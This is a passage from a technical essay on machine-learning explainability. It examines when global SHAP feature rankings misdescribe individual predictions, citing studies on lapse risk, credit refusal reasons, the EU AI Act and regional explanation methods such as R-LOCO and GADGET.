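Wyant, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting alcohol lapse risk up to two weeks in advance*, counted how often the feature that ranked first for the whole dataset also ranked first for an individual prediction. They followed 151 people in early recovery from alcohol use disorder for up to three months. Four times a day, the participants answered questions on their phones about drinking, craving, stress, mood and risky situations. The researchers used these answers to build models that predicted whether a person would drink within a given 24-hour window. One model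 covered the next 24 hours, and the others covered windows up to two weeks ahead.

The models had 285 features, too many for a useful ranking. SHAP values can be added together, so Wyant and colleagues summed them within seven categories, such as craving or past alcohol use. They ranked the categories globally by mean absolute SHAP, then counted the predictions in which each category had the highest SHAP value.

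| | Next 24 hours | Two weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Top category globally | Past alcohol use | Past alcohol use |
| Days on which past use came first | Under 20% | Under 30% |
| Category that came first most often | Stressful events | Past alcohol use |

In the model for the next 24 hours, past use ranked first less often than either stress, which had only a small global score, or people's confidence that they would stay abstinent. Wyant and colleagues point out that lapses occurred in under 8% of the prediction windows and that nearly half of the participants reported none. Most days had no recent lapse, but when there was one, it changed the prediction so much that past use topped the global ranking. The high average therefore didn't fit most days, whereas in the mortality model a low average hid rare large effects.

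The two measures are not quite comparable, though. The global score ignores signs, while the count, as Wyant and colleagues describe it, uses the highest value, not the largest absolute value. To see how much this can matter, suppose that past drinking raises the predicted risk by 2.3 units on 8% of days and lowers it by 0.2 on the rest. Stress raises the risk by 0.1 on half of the days and lowers it by 0.1 on the other half.

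| | Past drinking | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Days with the highest SHAP value | 8% | 92% |
| Days with the largest absolute SHAP value | 100% | 0% |

Past drinking has the larger effect every day, so the global order is right every day. But it has the highest value on only 8% of days, because on the others it lowers the risk. The figures of under 20% and under 30% may therefore overstate how often the global ranking was wrong about the size of an effect.

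Wyant and colleagues want an app to suggest support that fits the person's main risk that day, such as guided relaxation for stress or a way of riding out a craving. Choosing the category with the highest value is still sensible for this use, because a person who hasn't been drinking needs no advice about drinking. Global importance looked much the same across groups defined by sex, income, and race and ethnicity, so an analyst who checked only those groups would have missed how much the top category varied from day to day.

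*Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* uses a separate model for each participant to predict moods from behaviour such as phone use. How often people unlocked their phones was the most frequent predictor of feeling happy or elated, but it was among the four most important features for only half of the participants. For irritable or angry moods, the permutation importance of phone unlocks had a median of 0.017, and the middle half of participants ranged from 0.006 to 0.055. Some of this spread may be noise from fitting each model to one person's data.

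The same study takes average SHAP values near zero as a sign that the features had inconsistent directions of effect. This is weak evidence, because signed SHAP values usually average about zero even for a feature that has the same direction of effect for everybody.

In some models, the feature ranked first globally also ranks first for most people. In *A Multicohort Machine Learning Framework to Predict Mortality in Elderly Patients*, which covers people with heart disease, age had the strongest influence for most individuals in all four datasets. This is plausible for a feature with a strong effect and a wide range. But the exceptions can still form a recognisable group, such as patients of about average age, as in the linear risk score.

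*An artificial intelligence interpretable tool to predict risk of deep vein thrombosis* reports a different order of top features for one example patient than for its whole population. It attributes this to each patient following a particular path through the model's decision trees, so a prediction may depend on features that other patients' predictions don't use. This is much like the switch model, although SHAP also credited inactive features in that model.

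### Differences that come from retraining or sampling

A ranking can also change when nothing about the patient has changed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on a breast cancer dataset and measured how often pairs of correlated features swapped places in the SHAP ranking. A rate of 50% would mean the order within a pair was random.

| Pair of features | Correlation | How often the order flipped |
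|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |

Published studies had presented the order of these features as stable. Each ranking accurately described the model it came from, but retraining the model might well have reversed the order. When features are this strongly correlated, the global ranking is therefore no more reliable a standard than the patient's own. If perimeter ranks above area for the cohort but below it for a patient, the doctor may learn nothing about the patient from the difference.

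Some explainers add random variation of their own. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran KernelSHAP five times for each case on the same model and recorded whether the leading feature changed. Its "any-seed" rate is the share of cases in which the leading feature was not the same in all five runs, and its "pairwise" rate is the share of pairs of runs with different leading features. If income ranks first in four runs and debt ranks first in the fifth, the case counts as changed under the any-seed rate, but only four of the ten pairs differ.

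The leading feature changed substantially on Give Me Some Credit (GMSC), a public dataset about borrowers, and less on the two smaller datasets. A larger background sample did not reliably reduce the disagreement. Lundberg and colleagues' algorithm avoids this kind of variation for tree models, but the order can still change when somebody retrains the model.

A hospital that wants to know whether a patient really differs from the cohort could run the explainer several times and retrain the model several times. A difference that persists is unlikely to come from the random seed, but it could still come from the explainer's bias towards globally important features, which repetition does not remove.

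### The reasons for refusing a loan

United States law requires lenders to explain individual decisions. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down an applicant must state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal reasons for the decision. A lender cannot simply refer to its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low. According to the official commentary on the regulation, a list of more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

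The commentary describes two acceptable methods for choosing the reasons from a scoring system. Both select the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. The first method uses the average for all applicants, and the second uses the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. A lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

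For a score that simply adds up points, these methods are closely related to SHAP. If $s_j(x_j)$ is the number of points that an applicant gets for factor $j$, the comparison with all applicants is

$$s_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[s_j(X_j)]$$

which is the interventional SHAP value of the factor with all applicants as the background. The other method changes the background to applicants who narrowly passed. In both cases, the most negative values give the reasons for the refusal.

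Li's simulated credit score can show what happens if a lender uses a global list instead. The score adds points for history and subtracts them for the other three features. Suppose the pass mark is 700 and an applicant with the values below scores 692.

| | History | Inquiries | Delinquencies | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's value | 22 | 3 | 22 | 0.8 |
| Average value | 25 | 5 | 12 | 0.5 |
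| Mean absolute SHAP, all applicants | 31 | 38 | 24 | 25 |
| Her points, compared with all applicants | −7.5 | +30 | −40 | −30 |
| Her points, compared with applicants who score 700 (approximate) | +3 | +46 | −34 | −24 |

Inquiries and history are the two most important factors globally. A refusal letter that named them would tell this applicant that she had too many inquiries, although her inquiries raised her score by 30 points compared with the average. Delinquencies, the main reason she was refused, come last in the global ranking. The ranking also doesn't show whether a factor raised or lowered her score, and only factors that lowered it can be reasons for refusing her.

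Both of the commentary's methods put delinquencies first and utilization second. They differ on history because they use different reference groups. The applicant's history is slightly below the average for all applicants but slightly above the average for people who just passed. A letter based on the first comparison could therefore give three reasons and a letter based on the second only two, and both would be acceptable.

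It is less clear how to apply the commentary to a model with interactions, because such a model does not award separate points for each factor. The lender then needs a rule for dividing the score among the factors, and an instance-wise explainer may not be enough. If the lender's model worked like the switch model, the largest SHAP values could belong to factors that the applicant's own formula did not use. If the lender used KernelSHAP, the first reason in the letter might depend on the random seed. Retraining is a smaller concern, because the letter only has to explain the model that made the decision.

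### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's rule covers more kinds of decision. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. These systems include those that assess individuals' creditworthiness, except for systems that detect fraud. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

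A global description may help with the first part. An applicant could learn that the bank uses a score, which kinds of information go into it, and whether staff can overrule it. The second part concerns the decision about her. If she is an exception, a list of factors that matter for most applicants does not describe the main elements of that decision.

Günther and colleagues, whose theorems concern what an explanation reveals about a complex model, doubt that instance-wise explanations are enough either. They "find it hard to imagine" that current local post-hoc methods could be considered appropriate under the Act. They suggest that a developer should also disclose something about the model, such as a guarantee that it is simple or changes slowly, or explain a whole region around the case.

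This argument is mathematical, and legal scholars still disagree about how to interpret such rights. A court might decide that the "main elements" of a decision are the few factors that counted most against the applicant. An explanation could then satisfy the article without revealing much about how the model treats other people. But if the explanation is meant to let the applicant contest the decision, she may need to know what would have happened with slightly different values, which she can't learn from a list of attributions.

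Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main obligations for high-risk systems, so when lenders must have their systems ready depends on the timetable in the amended text.

### How people read explanations

A correct explanation can still mislead readers who apply it to the wrong question. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues studied how people without technical training generalise from single cases to a whole model. They showed SHAP explanations of individual predictions in a spreadsheet-like interface to 40 people in moderated sessions and to 107 online workers. Participants became less confident that they understood the model once the researchers examined their understanding. The researchers call this an illusion of explanatory depth.

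Data scientists make such mistakes too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed.

More recent studies with clinicians have had more favourable results, but the questions were easier. Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, showed clinicians a device that helps to diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians strongly preferred the display that included SHAP values. All felt that the values improved their understanding, and they scored almost perfectly when asked to interpret them.

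This shows that clinicians can read the display, but not that they know how the device would respond to a different patient, which is closer to what Chromik and colleagues examined. A reader also can't tell from the display whether the SHAP values identify the features the model used for this patient.

Clinicians may even prefer a global chart when looking at an individual patient. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), each clinician reviewed three anonymised patient cases with four kinds of explanation: a global SHAP chart, a SHAP chart for the patient, a LIME explanation, and a statement of how the risk would change if, for example, the patient's cholesterol were lower. The clinicians rated the global chart highest for visual clarity and clinical utility, giving it 4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for LIME. One clinician said the global chart "clearly highlights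 the most important risk drivers".

The global chart ranks systolic blood pressure, diastolic blood pressure and cholesterol highest, and it is the same for every patient. It cannot show whether blood pressure was the main risk for any of the three patients, so clinicians' high rating of its clinical utility is a warning sign. But the ratings measured what clinicians liked, not whether the chart led them to a wrong conclusion about a patient. The comparison with LIME also mixes two differences, because the charts use different methods and only LIME's describes a single patient.

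A simple experiment could directly test whether global charts mislead clinicians about individual patients. Researchers could show one group a global chart and then a patient for whom the top feature contributed nothing. A second group would see the patient's own explanation instead of the chart. Both groups would then say what they thought had raised the patient's risk. The share who wrongly named the top global feature would measure an error that clarity ratings don't capture.

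How a chart presents the numbers can also change their meaning. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* compares three kinds of explanation on synthetic patient cases: attributions, rules, and counterfactuals, which show what changes to the input would alter the prediction. The attributions come from Integrated Gradients, with median values from 100 training cases as the baseline. Clinicians see standardised scores, calculated by subtracting the average of each case's scores and dividing by their standard deviation.

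Standardising the scores within each case puts all cases on the same scale but removes information that matters for a single patient. Suppose three features raise a patient's predicted risk by 5, 1 and 0 points. Their average is 2, so the standardised scores are about 1.4, −0.5 and −0.9. The second feature raised the risk but has a negative score, so a reader could easily mistake it for a protective factor. A patient whose features contributed 0.5, 0.1 and 0 points would get the same three scores, although none of those features changed the prediction much.

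### Scores read as facts about the world

Researchers also mistake a model's importance scores for findings about the people or things in the data. Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 181 business-research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. Human coders and a language model classified each paper, and the team settled any disagreements. They found that 42.5% of the papers presented the explanations as evidence about the real relationship between the features and the outcome.

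The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the other 125. Wang and colleagues cite papers that used SHAP to infer which smartphone features customers prefer and what drives the satisfaction of hotel guests. Of the 181 papers, 97.8% interpreted the strength of features and 75.4% interpreted the direction of their effects. These interpretations are legitimate as long as they concern the model, but it is a mistake to replace "the model predicts more downloads" with "people download more".

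In a small simulation, Lundberg and colleagues generated outcomes that depended only on age and body mass index, then fitted a linear model that also used the other features of the mortality data. As they made the true relationship less linear, the model began to rely on irrelevant features. An accurate explanation of that model would list those features, and a researcher might report them as risk factors.

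Wang and colleagues tested the problem on 81 simulated datasets of 5,000 samples each. They varied the number of features, the correlation between them, and the amount of nonlinearity and interaction, and chose the best of several kinds of model for each dataset. They then scored the explanations in two ways. For direction, they changed one feature of a sample by an amount $\delta$ and checked whether its attribution moved the same way as the true outcome:

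$$\operatorname{sign}\big(e_j(x + \delta) - e_j(x)\big) = \operatorname{sign}\big(G(x + \delta) - G(x)\big)$$

Here $e_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$, $G$ is the formula that generated the outcomes, and $x + \delta$ is the sample with only feature $j$ changed. If the true outcome barely changes, the attribution should barely change either. To measure strength, they ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value, once for the trained model and once for $G$, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

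The explanations often looked reasonable on average, but the results varied widely, and some were badly wrong even when the model predicted well. High accuracy was necessary for a reliable explanation but not sufficient. Correlation between features was the main factor that made the explanations less reliable, which is consistent with the unstable breast cancer rankings. Nonlinearity and interactions had little practical effect.

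Interactions may still distort individual explanations despite that last result. The strength score compares two global rankings, so it cannot detect a ranking that is wrong for a minority. It also applies SHAP to both the model and the true formula, so any error common to both cancels out. In the switch model, perfect training would give a perfect strength score even though SHAP credits inactive features. The direction score is stricter. When an inactive feature changes, its SHAP value moves but the true outcome stays the same, and the score counts this as an error unless the movement is very small.

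Wang and colleagues suggest training several models that predict about equally well and comparing their explanations. In their simulations, close agreement between the explanations was a good sign that the feature ranking matched the true formula, while agreement between the models' predictions was less informative. They recommend using SHAP and LIME to propose hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

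## Explaining groups of similar cases

A single ranking for the whole dataset can be wrong for a minority of cases, and an explainer that scores each case separately can still credit features that the model did not use for that case. Regional explanations fall between these two approaches. They divide the samples into regions, which are groups on which the model behaves similarly, and explain each region separately. In the switch model, which returns $X_1 + X_2$ or $X_3 + X_4$ depending on which side of a threshold $X_6$ falls, the right regions are the two sides of that threshold. On real data nobody knows the regions in advance, and the methods differ mainly in how they look for them.

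### Grouping samples by what matters to them

R-LOCO, the regional method of Amoukou and Brunel, groups samples for which the same features matter:

1. Fit one model with all the features, and another for each feature left out.
2. For each sample, list how much the loss rises without each feature.
3. Cluster the samples on these lists.
4. Average the lists within each cluster. The result is the explanation for every member.
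5. Assign a new sample to the cluster whose members have the most similar feature values, and give it that cluster's explanation.

The method needs only a table of inputs and predictions, so an outside auditor could apply it to a model that its owner keeps private.

Clustering samples on their feature values instead in step 3 would be unreliable in the switch model. The features are independent and uniform, so the distribution of their values does not reflect the two formulas. K-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each sample to the nearest of $k$ centres, could halve the data equally well along any of the six features, and only a split along $X_6$ would be right. When Amoukou and Brunel clustered on the inputs and fitted a decision tree to describe the clusters, the tree split first on $X_5$, which has no effect on the output.

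The lists of loss increases do reflect the formulas. They average $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0, 0, 0, \tfrac13)$ on one side of the switch and $(0, 0, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0, \tfrac13)$ on the other. If $\Delta_j$ is a sample's loss increase for feature $j$, the sample is closer to the first centre exactly when

$$\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 > \Delta_3 + \Delta_4$$

For a sample that uses $X_1 + X_2$, the right-hand side of the rule is zero, so the sample is assigned to the correct group. The score of $X_6$ cancels out of the rule, yet the tree that described these clusters first split on $X_6$ at zero. In the synthetic test, clustering on importance found 97% of the active features, compared with 89% for clustering on inputs.

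Step 5 is weaker. The published rule adds up a new sample's distances to all the members of each cluster and picks the cluster with the smallest total. If one cluster holds 95% of the samples and the other 5%, the small cluster has the smaller total for every new sample.

Averaging the distances removes this fault but can still put the boundary in the wrong place. Suppose that only samples with $X_6$ above 0.9 use $X_3 + X_4$, and that the two clusters match the two groups exactly. With plenty of data, and with distance measured as the sum of the differences in each feature, new samples with $X_6$ between 0.38 and 0.9 would get the minority's explanation even though they all use the majority's formula. These samples make up 26% of the population. Smaller clusters might reduce the error. A decision tree fitted to the cluster labels could make the assignments instead, since it can place a threshold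 at 0.9.

### Pure and mixed clusters

Theorem 4.1 of Amoukou and Brunel covers the same models as their theorem on SHAP values, with a linear formula $f_k$ in each box-shaped region $A_k$. If a cluster $C$ lies entirely inside one region, its scores depend only on that region's formula:

$$C \subseteq A_k \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the scores for } C \text{ depend only on } f_k$$

SHAP values have no such guarantee.

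The proof covers only features that do not form a region's boundary, and the result is false for those that do. If the second formula in the switch model were $10X_3 + 10X_4$, the average score of $X_6$ among samples that use $X_1 + X_2$ would rise from 0.33 to 16.8. This is reasonable because the choice of formula matters more when the formulas differ more.

It is harder to meet the condition that the cluster lies inside one region, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that the clustering will achieve this. If a share $q$ of a cluster comes from the other side of the switch, $X_1$ averages $(1-q)/3$ and $X_3$ averages $q/3$. When $q$ is 10%, these averages are 0.30 and 0.03, and the explanation is still useful for the other 90% of the cluster. When $q$ is 50%, the averages are equal, and the cluster's explanation is the same as the global one.

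### The counter-example and its repair

In Amoukou and Brunel's small example $f(X_1, X_2) = X_2 \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(X_1)$, R-LOCO cannot distinguish the region where $X_1$ is negative from the region where it is positive, because leaving out either feature increases the loss by $x_2^2$ in both. They fix this by adding to each sample's list the signed differences between the full prediction and the prediction without each feature. Leaving out either feature makes the best prediction 0, so both differences equal the output, which is $-x_2$ when $X_1$ is negative and $x_2$ when it is positive.

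Amoukou and Brunel conclude that a clustering algorithm can now easily distinguish the regions, but it cannot if $X_2$ is symmetric around zero, like the features in their other examples. A sample with $x_1 < 0$ and $x_2 = 0.5$ and a sample with $x_1 > 0$ and $x_2 = -0.5$ have the same list, $(0.25, 0.25, -0.5, -0.5)$. The signed differences separate positive outputs from negative ones, but each group contains samples from both regions. The repair would work if $X_2$ were always positive, because a negative output would then imply that $X_1$ is negative.

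The output rises with $X_2$ in one region and falls in the other, so a method that compares slopes or whole curves can find the two regions.

### Trees that split where effects differ

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, compare the samples' individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves for one feature. They shift every curve so that it averages zero, which leaves only its shape. A decision tree then tries every split on the other features and measures how far the curves in each resulting region $A$ lie from the region's average curve:

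$$R(A) = \sum_{i \in A} \sum_k \big(h_i(t_k) - \bar h_A(t_k)\big)^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the shifted curve of sample $i$, $\bar h_A$ is the average curve and the $t_k$ are values of the feature. The tree keeps the split with the smallest total and repeats the search inside each region. In the counter-example, a single split at $X_1 = 0$ makes the curves for $X_2$ identical within each region.

Herbinger and colleagues tested this on a random forest fitted to data in which the slope of one feature was −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on two others. Two levels of splits removed 97.5% of the spread between the curves. An older method, VINE, clusters the curves and then looks for rules that describe the clusters. With five initial clusters, its groups still mixed curves of different shapes.

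REPID finds separate regions for each feature, so analyzing ten features may produce ten different partitions. GADGET, the method in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, adds up the spread for all the features of interest and finds one partition for them. It also works with SHAP values and with accumulated local effects (ALE), which build a curve from small changes around real samples.

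Other trees look for regions where explainers agree. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) shows that many explainers disagree because they handle interactions differently. Its FD-Trees therefore look for regions where the model is close to a sum of one-feature effects. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to disagreements that come from correlated features. One of its examples contains the term $3X_1X_2$, where $X_2$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The effect of $X_1$ is zero on average when $X_2$ is unknown and $3x_1x_2$ when it is known. After a split on $X_2$, both effects are $3x_1$ in the region where $X_2 = 1$ and $-3x_1$ in the region where $X_2 = -1$.

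A region without interactions can still contain people with different rankings. The linear risk score, which adds 0.4 points per year of age and 2 per earlier admission, has no interactions for these trees to remove by splitting. Yet age matters more for a 60-year-old with no admissions, and admissions matter more for a 60-year-old with five. R-LOCO could separate these two patients because it groups patients by the size of the effects. If the outcome is the score itself, the loss increase for age is 16 for both patients, while the increase for admissions is 1 for the first and 81 for the second. Trees like REPID and GADGET handle interactions, while R-LOCO also handles unusual values.

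### Masking tests on real data

Amoukou and Brunel compared R-LOCO with SHAP, clustered SHAP and the FD-Trees of Laberge and colleagues on two real datasets, Diabetes and California (house prices). Clustered SHAP groups samples by their SHAP values and averages those values within each group. For each method, Amoukou and Brunel set every sample's $k$ most important features to zero and recorded how much the error of an XGBoost model rose. They then repeated this with the $k$ least important features, where a smaller rise is better.

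| Dataset | Masking the most important features | Masking the least important features |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | R-LOCO best | R-LOCO best |
| California | R-LOCO best for the top three, FD-Trees slightly better beyond that | R-LOCO best |

On Diabetes, FD-Trees were R-LOCO's strongest competitor. Clustered SHAP did no better there than ordinary SHAP, so grouping alone does not explain R-LOCO's lead. Amoukou and Brunel infer that SHAP values contain too little information to identify the model's regions.

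The test suits R-LOCO, however, because R-LOCO ranks features by how much the error rises without them, while SHAP explains predictions whether or not they are accurate. Zero is also an odd replacement for some features. Unless the data are centred, setting a Californian house's latitude to zero moves it to the equator, so the result depends on how the model handles locations outside its training data.

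R-LOCO saves time over SHAP when new cases keep arriving, because most of its time goes into training. On the California data, it took 33.5 seconds to train and 0.03 seconds to explain the test samples, while SHAP took 20.7 seconds in total.

### Displays that keep individuals visible

A chart can show every individual without dividing them into regions. In an ICE plot for $X_1$ in the evenly split switch model, half of the curves rise with a slope of 1 and half are flat. The average curve has a slope of ½, which matches none of them. A SHAP scatter plot has one dot per sample, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In this model, the dots for $X_1$ lie on two lines, with slopes of 0.75 and 0.25.

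The SHAP and ICE plots both show two groups, but only the ICE plot shows that $X_1$ has no effect in one of them. SHAP splits the effect of an interaction among the features involved. In an example from *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, the slopes in the SHAP plot were half those in the ICE plot.

Neither plot shows which feature separates the groups. An analyst can colour the curves or dots by a second feature, and colouring by $X_6$ would show the switch. Colouring works less well when several features interact, and a model with hundreds of features would need hundreds of plots. ICE curves also cover combinations of values that never occur in the data. GADGET can search for the separating feature automatically, and the analyst can then plot the curves for each region. For example, in hourly bike rental data it separates working days from other days because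 their curves have different shapes.

### Alone and in context

Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, keeps the individual case but gives each feature more than one number. The method compares the case $x$ with randomly drawn background cases $z$. For feature $i$, it calculates

$$a = f(x_i, z_{-i}) - f(z), \qquad b = f(x) - f(z_i, x_{-i})$$

and averages both over the background cases. The standalone effect $a$ is the change from putting the case's value of feature $i$ into a background case. The in-context effect $b$ is the change from restoring that value when all the other features already have the case's values. Their difference, $b - a$, is the interaction effect. Each feature then gets one of six labels:

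- inactive: neither effect is large enough to matter
- standalone: the two effects are about the same
- amplified: the effect is stronger in context
- reversed: the effect changes sign in context
- redundant: the effect is weaker in context, and the other features make up at least half of the loss
- gated: the effect is weaker in context, and the other features do not make up for it

The next table applies this to the sample from the evenly split switch model for which SHAP ranked two inactive features highest. The labels use exact averages and Oh's default thresholds.

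| | $X_1 = 0.2$ | $X_2 = 0.1$ | $X_3 = 0.9$ | $X_4 = -0.8$ | $X_5$ | $X_6 = -0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.225 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Standalone | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| In context | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Label | amplified | standalone | redundant | gated | inactive | amplified |

Each SHAP value is exactly halfway between the other two numbers because every interaction here involves only two features. The in-context effects are correctly zero for both inactive features. $X_4$ is also labeled correctly, because $X_6$ has switched it off. $X_3$ should have the same label, but the active features happen to push the output in the same direction as $X_3$ would have, and the rule wrongly classifies this as substitution.

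Oh's tests show the same difficulty. On trained models, the method correctly identified about 97% or more of the standalone, amplified and reversed features, but only 76% of the gated and 74% of the redundant ones. Applying the rules to Shapley interaction values worked about as well, so an analyst who already has those values can reuse them. The labels also depend on a threshold, the smallest effect that the user considers relevant. At the default threshold, the labels matched those for the true formula in 95% of cases, but with a threshold a tenth as large, they matched in only 60% to 70%.

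On four real datasets, between 45% and 57% of pairs of nearly identical SHAP values had different labels. In a model of medical insurance charges, the interaction effect of smoking averaged +\$7,198 for smokers with a body mass index of 30 or more and −\$8,804 for other smokers. The +\$7,198 average comes from only seven people.

In-context effects cannot replace standalone ones. If a lender refuses anyone who has either of two problems, an applicant with both will still be refused after correcting only one. Each problem therefore has an in-context effect of zero, although together they explain the refusal.

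### The costs of regions

Regions suit models that change abruptly better than models that change gradually. In the product model $f = x_1 x_2$, with both features between 0 and 1, the slope in $x_1$ is $x_2$, which changes gradually. A split at $x_2 = 0.5$ gives average slopes of 0.25 and 0.75. Two people with $x_2$ at 0.49 and 0.51 then get very different explanations, although their true slopes are almost the same. Each explanation is off by about 0.24.

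More regions reduce this error. With $k$ equal regions, the variance of the slopes within regions is $1/k^2$ of the original, so two regions remove 75% of it and four remove 94%. But a reader has to learn a separate explanation for each region, and each explanation is based on fewer samples. Separating cases by five independent switches would take 32 regions, which leaves about 31 samples per region in a dataset of 1,000.

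A region can also combine a small group with members of a larger one. The GADGET simulations required at least 40 samples per region. In a dataset of 500, a 5% minority has only 25 members, so any region containing all of them would also need at least 15 samples from the majority. The region's average would then misdescribe the minority, though less severely than a global ranking would.

Some splits reflect weaknesses of the method. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, the version of GADGET based on ICE curves split a neural network's data on the wrong feature first in 30% of runs. The version based on ALE always chose the right one. The version based on SHAP values has to recalculate them inside every region. Without recalculation, it made the necessary second split in only about 10% of runs in a test with nested interactions. With recalculation, it did so in 87% of runs for an XGBoost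 model. To avoid splits on chance patterns, *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* recommends first shuffling the outcomes and retraining the model many times. GADGET then uses only features whose effects vary more in the original model than in almost all of the retrained ones to build the tree.

Analysts can check how much variation is still averaged over by reporting the share of the original spread that remains within the regions. Herbinger and colleagues did this for a model of survival on the *Titanic*. Splits on sex, passenger class, fare and port of embarkation removed 64% of the spread in the curves for age. With 36% remaining, a passenger's own curve could still differ noticeably from the regional average.

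### Checking a global ranking before applying it to individuals

An analyst can combine these methods to test whether a global ranking suits the individuals in a dataset:

1. Write down the question that individuals will ask, and choose a score for single cases that answers it.
2. Score a large random sample of cases that the model was not trained on. Repeat this with different random seeds to see how much the scores vary by chance.
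3. Count the cases whose most important features differ from the global ones, ignoring near-ties.
4. Fit a small decision tree that predicts which cases differ. Report the failure rate in its worst group as well as the overall rate.
5. Take some cases from each group and replace their supposedly important features with other people's values. Check the effects both alone and in context, since the score from step 1 may itself credit inactive features.
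6. If failures are rare in every group, use the global ranking. If they are concentrated in one group, give that group its own ranking and check it in the same way. If no simple rule describes them, explain each case separately.

For the switch model with a 5% minority, step 3 would show that the two features ranked highest globally among $X_1$ to $X_4$ fail for 5% of cases. The tree in step 4 would split at $X_6 = 0.9$ and show that they fail for every case above that value.

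The acceptable failure rate depends on the use. A few failures may not matter to someone choosing which data to clean, but a lender that refuses loans has to give each rejected applicant the right reasons. The check also needs enough cases. A random sample of 300 will include only about three members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, too few for the tree to find.
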